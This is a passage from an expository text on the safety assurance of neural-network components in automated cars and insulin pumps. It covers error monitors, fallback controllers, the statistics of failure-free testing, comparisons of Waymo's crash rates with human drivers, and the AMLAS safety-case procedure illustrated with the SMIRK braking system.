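Ferreira and colleagues therefore score the two abilities separately. They tested one monitor that watched a classifier's inputs, one that watched its internal values and one that watched its outputs. The 79 test datasets covered new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, gradual changes in the images and deliberate attacks. The monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. The benchmark dates from 2021, so newer monitors may do better.

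Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that two popular families of detectors have errors that no tuning can remove. One treats an uncertain answer as a sign of an unfamiliar input, and the other looks for inputs that produce values inside the network far from those seen in training. They found that larger networks and more training data did not solve the problem.

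Their criticism weakens the case for confidence monitors less than it might seem. A good network will be uncertain about a familiar but blurred image that could show either a pedestrian or a cyclist. Flagging that image is a mistake if the monitor is meant to find unfamiliar images, but sensible if it is meant to find likely errors. Confidence monitors are still poor at detecting errors that the network makes with high confidence.

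### The price of a false alarm

Suppose a network makes 10,000 decisions and 1% are wrong. Its monitor catches 80% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct decisions.

| | Network wrong | Network right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No flag | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor misses 20 errors, and 495 of its 575 flags cause needless fallbacks, so only 14% of its flags are correct. This is still far better than chance, since flagging 575 decisions at random would catch about six errors rather than 80.

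Whether the monitor makes the system safer depends on how harmful its fallbacks are compared with the errors it catches. Let H be the average harm from an error that gets through and F the average harm from a fallback. The total harm is 100H without the monitor and 20H + 575F with it. The monitor therefore helps if 80H is greater than 575F, or when an error is more than about 7.2 times as harmful as a fallback. Slowing down on an empty street easily meets that condition if the error would be failing to detect a pedestrian, but stopping on a motorway might not.

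If only 20 of the 100 errors could hurt anyone and the monitor catches 16 of those, 559 of its 575 fallbacks don't prevent any harm.

At the same percentages, a car would fall back needlessly far more often than a pump. A car making ten decisions a second would reach 10,000 decisions in less than 17 minutes and fall back needlessly about once every two seconds. A pump that doses every five minutes would take nearly 35 days to reach 10,000 decisions and fall back needlessly about 14 times a day. Neither rate is acceptable if each fallback interrupts the journey or the treatment. Designers can reduce needless fallbacks by raising the threshold or waiting for several flags in a row, but the monitor will then miss more errors or catch them later.

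### A simple controller behind the learned one

A fallback can be a complete second controller. In a Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally chooses the action, and a simple controller that engineers trust is the backup. A monitor lets the learned controller continue only while the backup could still bring the system to safety.

Suppose the car that needs 18.8 metres to stop from 15 m/s has a trusted controller that only brakes and a monitor that checks the gap to a stationary vehicle every 0.1 seconds. At 15 m/s the car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the trusted controller must take over at any check where the gap is below 20.3 metres. Waiting for the next check would leave less than the 18.8 metres the car needs to stop. Engineers then have to verify only the braking rule and the switch, whatever the size of the network. But if both controllers use the same detector and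 it misses the stationary vehicle, neither will brake.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to insulin dosing. Its learned component is based on the meal-detecting network of Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues. Its trusted controller calculates a dose from the current glucose reading and the insulin still active. The controller's dosing function has 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 in OpenAPS, a widely used open-source system.

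GlucOS limits the network by comparing how much insulin it delivers with how much a trusted controller would. Any two sound algorithms should deliver about the same total over a long enough period, since the wearer's food determines how much insulin the body needs. A good predictive algorithm mainly delivers it earlier. Every five minutes, both controllers calculate a dose, and the software adds up the differences between their doses over the past three hours. The network's total may exceed the trusted controller's by at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount the wearer needs without food.

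For a wearer who needs one unit an hour, that limit is 3 units. In the earlier example of a falsely detected 50-gram meal, the limit would reduce the dose only from 3.75 units to 3, which could still lower glucose by 120 mg/dL in theory. The body's glucose production should use up the surplus insulin over the next three hours, but Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that glucose could still fall too low. The limit protects much better against repeated or very large doses.

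They tested it on 21 virtual patients. To imitate a faulty or malicious network, they multiplied its doses by ten.

| Controller | Average time from 70 to 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Trusted controller alone | 82.5% |
| Network alone | 88.4% |
| Network with limit | 86.8% |
| Network giving ten times the dose, no limit | 0% |
| Network giving ten times the dose, with limit | 78.2% |

Without the limit, the tenfold doses kept every virtual patient below 70 mg/dL all the time, which would have killed real people. The limit prevented this, and it reduced time in range by less than two percentage points when the network was working correctly. Time in range doesn't distinguish high glucose from low, so the 78.2% doesn't show how much of the remaining time patients spent with dangerously low glucose.

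The evidence from real use is much more limited. Seven people took part, but only one used GlucOS to deliver insulin. In his first full week with the network, he spent no time below 70 mg/dL and 97.2% of the time in range, compared with 96.3% in range on the trusted controller. The pump followed the network's command 39.9% of the time and the trusted controller's 27.1% of the time. The two agreed the rest of the time. One week of data from one person is too little to establish how often the system would fail.

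The other six used only its alerts, which predict low glucose in the next 15 minutes by extending a straight line through the last 20 minutes of readings. The average share of time they spent below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months, although taking part in a study may have made them more attentive.

Trusted code needs checking too. The researchers translated important parts of their program into a language for mathematical proofs and found nine bugs. All nine were in less obvious places outside the core algorithms, such as the user settings, which affected those algorithms in subtle ways.

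### Judging insulin commands in context

A fixed dose limit doesn't account for the wearer's condition, even though 2 units of insulin may be right at a glucose of 250 mg/dL and dangerous at 80. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote 12 rules that depend on that condition. Under one rule, the controller must not increase insulin if glucose is below target and falling while active insulin is above a threshold and rising. A program learned each patient's thresholds from simulated runs with faults.

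The monitored controllers were conventional, but the monitor needs only glucose readings and insulin commands, so it could also work with a neural controller. The researchers simulated 20 patients for 12 hours at a time, without meals or exercise. They injected faults into the controller, such as an insulin rate stuck at its maximum, in 8,820 runs on each of two simulators. Without a monitor, 34% of the runs on one simulator and 39% on the other led to hazardous glucose levels.

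The new monitor raised the alarm about two hours before the hazard on average. The researchers then let it and three others correct the commands:

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Context rules with learned thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Forecast from a glucose model | 4.3% | 123 |

The decision tree gave the earliest warnings but caused the most new hazards. On one simulator, it raised false alarms in 56% of the runs that would have been harmless, and needless corrections to insulin can be dangerous. Even the best monitor failed to prevent 46% of the hazards, partly because a pump cannot raise glucose after an overdose.

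These results probably overstate the monitor's performance. The test faults were of the same kinds as those used to learn the thresholds, and the researchers assumed that the glucose readings were correct, so a failing sensor could cause errors in both the controller and the monitor. For three patients, replacing personal thresholds with ones learned from other people raised the share of missed hazards from at most 2% to between 21% and 28%. Developers could not safely give a real wearer overdoses to learn personal thresholds, so they would have to rely on a simulation of that person.

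### When the driver is the fallback

Some automated cars can hand control to a person, but that person is a useful fallback only if they are paying attention. The SafeSCAD project at the University of York addressed this problem for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane at up to 60 km/h and prompt the driver to take over when necessary. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a control loop that monitors both the driver and the car.

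Eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch record the driver's gaze, heart rate and sweating. A neural network called DeepTake uses these measurements and data from the car to predict whether the driver would respond to a request, how quickly, and how well they would then drive. It was 96%, 93% and 83% accurate on the three predictions, respectively. The software combines these predictions with the car's speed to rate the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.

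Rating a distracted driver as attentive would be a dangerous misclassification in this system. The project tried to guard against such errors by verifying the network before use. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, explain how a tool can prove that one specific confusion never occurs near a given input. Their example is labelling a driver with fast reactions as slow. Labelling a slow driver as fast is more dangerous here, and the same kind of check could cover it. They also group similar inputs that have the same label and prove that the network gives the same answer within a certain distance of each group's centre.

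SafeSCAD's designers planned to use these proven regions while the car is driving. If the current sensor data fell outside them, the software would lower the driver's attention rating as a precaution. The proof could then be used for monitoring even though it is incomplete, but a driver whose data are merely unusual would get unnecessary alerts.

A separate controller decides which alerts to use and whether to slow down. The researchers had a program search for good designs instead of writing one by hand. With two alerts, two speeds and three attention levels, there are 16 situations in which the driver is not fully attentive and eight possible responses to each, which makes 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. The program used a model checker to calculate the expected risk, nuisance and progress of each candidate it tried over a four-hour drive. In 99 seconds it produced a set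 of good compromises that lets a designer choose how much nuisance to accept in exchange for less risk.

The calculated risk is only as reliable as the figures for how quickly drivers lose and regain attention, which have to come from studies of real drivers. In 2021 the project was still connecting the verification results to the attention ratings and had not yet tested the complete system in a driving simulator.

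### Whether a safe fallback exists

Calinescu and colleagues consider DeepTake's accuracy sufficient because the car can always stop if the driver fails to respond. However, they call stopping in a motorway lane a last resort, and the drivers behind may not expect it. Pulling over is often better, but the car must then perceive the next lane and the roadside correctly, perhaps just after its perception has failed. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco was pulling over when it dragged the pedestrian.

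Slowing down early is a gentler fallback. It gives the driver or a second sensor more time, and the car can speed up again if the alarm was false. But slowing down isn't enough for every hazard. A Waymo car, for example, slowed for floodwater and then drove into it.

For an insulin pump, the safest fallback depends on how long it lasts. Venugopalan and colleagues note that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Briefly pausing insulin delivery is therefore usually safer when the software suspects an overdose, but it is dangerous for someone with high glucose and little active insulin. When Zhou and colleagues' monitor predicted too little insulin, it gave a fixed maximum amount, which could cause an overdose if the alarm was false.

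GlucOS responds in stages. It compares the observed change in glucose with the change predicted from the insulin delivered. If glucose is falling slightly faster than predicted, the software raises its glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the difference reaches 30 mg/dL per hour, it stops the insulin, and if the pause lasts more than two hours, it alerts the wearer and switches to manual dosing. Over 90 days of one person's use, the difference reached that limit 9% of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes. In the week the researchers examined closely, exercise explained all five episodes of half an hour or more. However, a wearer who slept through the two-hour alert would be left without insulin until they woke up.

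A safe default is even harder to find for a wearable defibrillator, because withholding a needed shock and giving an unneeded one can both be fatal. The LifeVest, one such device, relies on the patient to cancel a false alarm.

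## Testing and the statistical evidence for safety

Even with monitors and fallbacks to catch some of a network's errors, engineers need to know how often the complete system hurts someone. They can run the system and count its failures, but the worst failures are so rare that even a long test may contain none. Engineers therefore also need to work out how much evidence of safety a test without failures provides.

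### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability exactly 5%. With any higher p, a clean record would have been less likely still. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

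p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The same rule gave the limit of one severe event every two weeks for the insulin controller that people used at home for 42 person-days, since 3/42 is 1/14 per day.

For a car, each mile can count as a trial. To support a claim of fewer than one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, developers need 3 × 100 million, or 300 million, miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not provide this evidence before a car goes on sale. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which reduces the distance to 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at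 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles when the RAND report came out.

Even a good car would probably fail this test. If its true rate is half a death per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths in 300 million miles is 1.5, and the chance of none is 22%. After one death, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developers need roughly 470 million miles in total to support the same claim.

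The calculation also assumes that the miles are independent and resemble the miles the car will drive later. When failures cluster, as they did in Waymo's construction-zone recall, a million miles driven in one good month provide less evidence than the formula implies.

### When the software changes

The rule applies to one system, and a software update produces a different one. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles on an old version and 20 million on a new one, with no deaths on either. The upper bound is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles if developers pool the miles, but 15 if they count only the new version's miles.

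Most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the miles driven on earlier versions wastes evidence. But pooling miles across versions assumes that the update made nothing worse, which was not true of the update that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. Without pooling, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need 60 weeks on one version to collect 300 million miles.

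Developers can justify counting some of the old version's test miles towards the new version by replaying recorded drives through both and examining every case where they act differently. This works best for small changes. A replay can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new behaviour, so developers need a simulator for any change that alters the rest of the scene.

### Searching for failures in simulation

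*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019), a review of 83 papers, describes detailed simulation as a common way for the car industry to cut the cost of testing. Simulated crashes injure nobody, but the rule of three also applies to random simulations of ordinary traffic, so the developers would still need 300 million simulated miles, most of them uneventful.

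Search-based testing looks for failures directly, using a number that measures how close each run came to breaking a safety rule. For the rule "always stay at least 2 metres from the vehicle ahead", that number is the smallest gap in metres during the run minus 2, which is negative if the car broke the rule. A search program runs a few scenarios, keeps those with the lowest numbers, changes them slightly and runs the new versions.

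In this invented example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s and starts braking as soon as it detects the vehicle:

| Run | Detection distance (m) | Braking (m/s²) | Final gap (m) | Margin (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 40 | 6 | 21.3 | 19.3 | Pass |
| Light fog | 30 | 6 | 11.3 | 9.3 | Pass |
| Dense fog | 24 | 6 | 5.3 | 3.3 | Pass |
| Dense fog, wet road | 24 | 5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Fail |

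The first three results are all "pass", which gives a search program no guidance. The margins show that fog brings the car closer to failure, so the program tries more fog and then adds a wet road.

This search finds faults efficiently, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur. It may return a combination of weather, paint and sunlight that almost never occurs on the road. It can also miss faults. If small changes to a foggy scenario all increase the margin, the program may stop there and never try a pedestrian in a costume.

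### Sampling rare failures

To estimate a rate, developers can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each failure counts with a weight:

weight = (probability of the scenario on the road) / (probability of the scenario in the test).

Suppose dense fog affects one approach in 1,000, and the car fails in 1% of foggy approaches and never in clear weather. The true failure rate is then one in 100,000, and a developer who sampled approaches as they occur would need about a million runs to see ten failures. If half the runs are foggy instead, 2,000 runs produce about ten failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, which is again one in 100,000.

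The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. The test includes only 1,000 clear-weather runs. If none of them fails, the rule of three shows only that the clear-weather failure rate is below 0.3%, a bound 300 times the estimated overall rate. A single clear-weather failure would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. Developers who have misjudged what confuses their network can therefore get an estimate that looks precise but is far too low.

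Another technique, splitting, uses the margin from the search. The simulator runs 1,000 approaches, keeps the 10% that came closest to breaking the rule, and starts new runs from partway through those. It repeats this until some runs break the rule. If one run in ten gets through each of five stages, the failure rate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the developers need about 5,000 runs. Splitting works well when failures develop gradually, as when a gap shrinks. It helps less with a misclassification that turns a comfortable drive into a collision within a second, because the earlier margins don't show which runs will fail.

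Assessing a poor system doesn't require such methods. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed six of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The researchers also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios. These results don't apply to commercial fleets, which run different software, but they show that an outside tester can find serious weaknesses before a system reaches the public.

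### What a simulated failure rate assumes

A rate measured in simulation applies to the road only if the network makes the same errors on simulated sensor data as on real data. Some simulators skip the sensors and give the decision component a correct list of objects, as in Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash. These can test braking and planning, but they leave out misclassification unless someone adds artificial errors at a realistic rate. Other simulators generate camera images and lidar measurements and run the perception network on them. The rate then depends on how well the simulated data reproduce the conditions that cause the network's errors, such as glare, dirt on the lens or a dark coat at dusk.

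Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of simulated dusk images but 4% of real ones. If one miss causes a collision, the simulated collision rate is a quarter of the real rate. If a collision takes three independent misses in a row, the simulated rate is 1/4³, or 1/64, of the real rate. More simulation runs would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

Developers can measure part of this gap by rebuilding a recorded drive in the simulator and comparing the network's labels frame by frame, but this covers only conditions they have already recorded. They should also report the simulator, its settings and the mix of scenarios, since all affect the rate. None of the papers that Zhang and Li reviewed, which date from 2011 to 2018, focused on defining the test configuration precisely.

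Simulated patients raise the same problem when the simulation assumes correct glucose readings, as the test of insulin monitors did.

### Checking recorded data against written rules

Recorded drives contain real sensor errors, but checking every label requires people to mark up each frame by hand. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) shows how a program can find some errors without those marks, using requirements written in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a notation for statements about objects, positions and time.

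One of their requirements is that a new object gets a class within one second and then keeps it until it disappears. The second half amounts to

class of object k in frame i = class of object k in frame j,

for every object k and every pair of frames i and j in which k appears after getting its first class.

The recording is a sequence of frames, each with a time and a list of objects. Each object has an identifier, a class, a probability and a position. The program steps through the frames and reports any object that breaks the rule. In a clip from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, a detector labelled someone a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the third, less than a tenth of a second after the first. The program can report this without knowing which label is correct, because at least one must be wrong.

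Other rules check positions. An object must not jump across the scene between frames, and every three-dimensional box the detector draws must contain at least one lidar measurement. The second rule would flag some phantom objects. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also ran their checks on the human labels in public datasets and found inconsistencies, which matters because developers train and score networks on those labels.

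Checking complicated rules that compare many objects over long periods can be slow, so the researchers identify a restricted form of the logic that a program can check efficiently. The method runs on finished recordings, not in a moving car.

The class rule, like a runtime monitor that checks for changing labels, misses an object that is misclassified the same way in every frame. It also depends on the tracking software to identify the same object across frames. If Uber's software gave the woman in Tempe a new identifier each time it reclassified her, no object would have changed class, and the rule would not have flagged an error. A second rule, that objects must not vanish while the view is unobstructed, would cover that case.

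### Comparing fleets with human drivers

Since the RAND report, one fleet has driven far enough for researchers to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which is Waymo's own research and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its outcomes include crashes with any reported injury and crashes that set off an airbag, and it sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

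Waymo publishes updated figures that use the same methods but have not themselves been peer reviewed. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It appeared in July 2026, but only as a preprint.

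| Source | Crashes counted | Waymo cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

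A fair human benchmark is hard to find because companies must report many trivial contacts, whereas human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Waymo instead focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and it raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports.

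Geography affects the benchmark even more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes, while the IIHS researchers used the average for the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is better in principle if its weighting is right, because a car in heavy city traffic faces more danger than one in a suburb. Its cars' injury crash rate in San Francisco is well below both benchmarks, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

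Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes sense for measuring how robotaxis affect road safety today, but a company's robotaxis could beat this average and still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver would.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they carry nobody who could be hurt. About half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of driverless crashes across all companies involved an injury, against 66% of crashes with human drivers. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injuries did. This is a good reason to think empty cars explain only part of the reduction in injuries.

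Jang's study includes other companies because it compares types of crash rather than crash rates, which would require mileage data. In fairly serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car rarely struck the other vehicle. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written descriptions and found that their wording influenced the results. In 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, the model identified it as the striking vehicle only seven times. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact points.

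Outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the present data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Outcome evidence for medical devices

Medical devices have no equivalent of these fleet figures. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published research for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. Lunde linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results. Only three devices (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes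 that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

The review covers all AI devices, so the percentages may differ for wearables. Its search could also have missed trials whose records don't name the device. Some devices also need less evidence, since a program that measures an organ on a scan affects the patient less directly than one that doses insulin. But even if the review missed nine out of ten outcome evaluations, about 98% of the devices would have no such evaluation.

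By the rule of three, developers of a wearable need 30 wearer-years without a severe low-glucose episode to support a claim of less than one episode per ten years of wear. A thousand wearers would accumulate that much wear in 11 days, so a pump already on the market could produce the evidence if someone recorded every episode. The insulin trials lasted only a few dozen person-days.

The sample size for testing a wearable defibrillator's sensitivity is the number of dangerous rhythms that occur, not the hours of wear. Showing a sensitivity above 99% takes about 300 such rhythms in a row without a miss. The Swiss registry recorded 17 episodes that needed a shock among 456 patients, so at that rate a study would need about 8,000 patients. Each patient would also need a second recorder, because the defibrillator doesn't store the rhythms it misses.

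### Do good fleet outcomes make error analysis unnecessary?

The Waymo results are good enough to support a serious objection to studying individual misclassifications. People care about injuries, and fleet data measure them directly. These data include the effects of every interaction between perception, prediction, braking and luck, which can only be estimated with a severity matrix or a simulator. Those estimates can be poor, as when a screening method gave critical braking scores to cars that were mostly outside the vehicle's path. Similarly, doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that patients do better.

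Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If a fleet already causes 82% fewer injury crashes, each month that developers spend tracing odd labels before expanding it could lead to injuries that the larger fleet would have prevented. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers.

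The objection is right about what has happened so far. Even if an analyst found thousands of misclassifications in Waymo's recordings, the crash data would still be strong evidence that the fleet was no more dangerous than human drivers.

The statistical evidence is weaker for rare, severe events. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test its effect on deaths. Suppose an unknown error kills one person every 500 million miles. There would be a 58% chance of no such death in 271 million miles, yet a fleet driving 10 billion miles a year would kill about 20 people a year through that error. The fleet might still be far safer than human drivers, who would cause about 100 deaths over the same distance. But those 20 deaths might be preventable, and developers could find the error beforehand only by looking for it. Crash rates also omit near misses. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus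 recall, so the violations did not raise its injury rate, although each one could have put a child in danger.

Software changes weaken the objection further. Waymo's figures combine many releases, so a bad update could raise the risk for weeks before the total changed noticeably. Although Waymo has the best outcome data, it still does the analysis that is unnecessary according to the objection. It tests each new version separately before release and later uses crash data to check whether those tests work, not to approve releases.

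New operating areas pose a similar problem. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities have little snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. In Austin, where service had just begun, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but the rate was based on two crashes, too few to show whether the cars were better or worse. A company entering a snowy city has no local crash record, so it has to decide whether to base its initial safety estimate on what it knows about its detector's errors in snow.

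## Building a safety case for a learned component

A new driverless car or insulin pump has no injury record, so its developers have only hazard ratings, test scores, partial proofs and simulation results. Somebody must judge whether this evidence shows that the system is safe enough, and a safety case sets out that judgement so that other people can check it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

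### Claims, evidence and doubts

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three basic parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can check, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Safety cases also state the context in which the claim should hold, and some record doubts about it, which specialists call defeaters. Here is an invented example for a braking system:

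| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car detects pedestrians early enough to stop |
| Context | Dry roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h |
| Argument | The car can stop if it detects the pedestrian at least 30 metres away, and the test approaches resemble real ones |
| Evidence | The car did so in all 3,000 test approaches |
| Doubt | None of the test pedestrians was pushing a bicycle |

The test recorded no late detections in 3,000 approaches. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that the rate of late detections is below 0.1%, but only for approaches like those in the test. Even if all 3,000 results are correct, the claim could be false for other approaches, so the doubt concerns the argument linking the evidence to the claim.

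A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. Engineers usually draw it as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a procedure from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a trained model. Its six stages use or produce 34 items, such as requirements, datasets and test logs. Developers go back to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem.

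In the first stage, engineers set the scope by using the safety requirements for the whole system to work out which wrong outputs of the model could contribute to each hazard. These errors are the critical misclassifications in the safety case. The engineers then decide how many of them the model has to avoid by itself. The requirement on the model can be looser if a conventional sensor or an attentive driver would catch some of them, although Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

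In the second stage, engineers turn "identify pedestrians" into measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness. The requirements must address the outputs identified in the hazard analysis, so a target for overall accuracy is not enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign, which is more dangerous to misread as 70 than as 30. A team could set a separate, stricter limit on how often the model misreads the sign as 70.

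The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. For example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Developers can rarely cover them all, so they must record and justify the gaps. Ranking misclassifications by severity would help them choose which gaps to fill first.

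Developers also divide the data into three sets. They train the model on the first and test it themselves on the second. The third is for verification. The people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they hide it from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to classify those particular images correctly without fixing the underlying weakness.

In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate models and choose one. Suppose five models all reach the minimum accuracy for every class, but each is best at a different class. The right choice depends on which errors matter most, and it may differ between town and country. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a model that refers patients with eye disease. It labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, while a human specialist did so 20 times on the same cases. Comparing how often each makes this dangerous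 error is more useful than comparing their overall accuracy.

In the fifth stage, people who did not develop the model verify every requirement by testing, formal proof or both. If they use a proof, they must explain why the formula they prove captures the original requirement. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that a formula about small pixel changes captures it. A proof that rules out one particular dangerous label can be more useful.

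The sixth stage is deployment. Engineers install the model in the system, run realistic scenarios and log erroneous behaviour. They can then see whether errors they had ranked as tolerable are still tolerable once the brakes or the pump respond to them.

AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and records that assumption. If the hazard analysis overlooked a dangerous misclassification, a team could complete all six AMLAS stages properly and never test for it.

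### SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. The radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A network with about 7.5 million parameters then uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, and two further checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

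The team chose a very small operational design domain so they could finish the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

Their hazard analysis found two critical misclassifications. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, somebody may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something else, known as ghost braking, the driver has almost no chance to counteract it, and the result can also be fatal. The team set these limits for objects that the radar has flagged:

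| Property | Requirement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | Within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% | Within 50 m |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | Within 80 m |
| Repeated misses | At most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences | Within 80 m |
| Position error | At most 50 cm | Within 80 m |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | Not specified |

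The limit on repeated misses is the most interesting, because a confusion matrix does not show whether errors persist. It is also stricter than it looks. If a network missed 7% of pedestrians and its misses were independent, it would pass only about 96% of the sequences. To pass 99%, it would have to lower its miss rate to about 3.3%.

The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation based on a tolerable number of injuries. The team then checked the figure empirically for SMIRK. Under AMLAS, such limits should come from existing systems, standards or domain experts, and a real car would need a much better justification than an earlier example.

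The simulator supplied 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The pedestrians had eight appearances. The network trained on three of them and the verification team used three others (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker), so the network could not pass by memorising figures. The verification engineers came from a different company from the one that led the network's development. They scored the network's performance separately for men, women, children, running pedestrians and pedestrians partly out of view.

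To limit ghost braking, the developers adjusted the network's confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. On 27,843 validation images, a threshold of 0.448 gave the permitted 0.1% of false detections. The testers count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. In two of the published examples, the network found the pedestrian but drew the box too small or too large. Both count as false detections, although braking would have been the right response.

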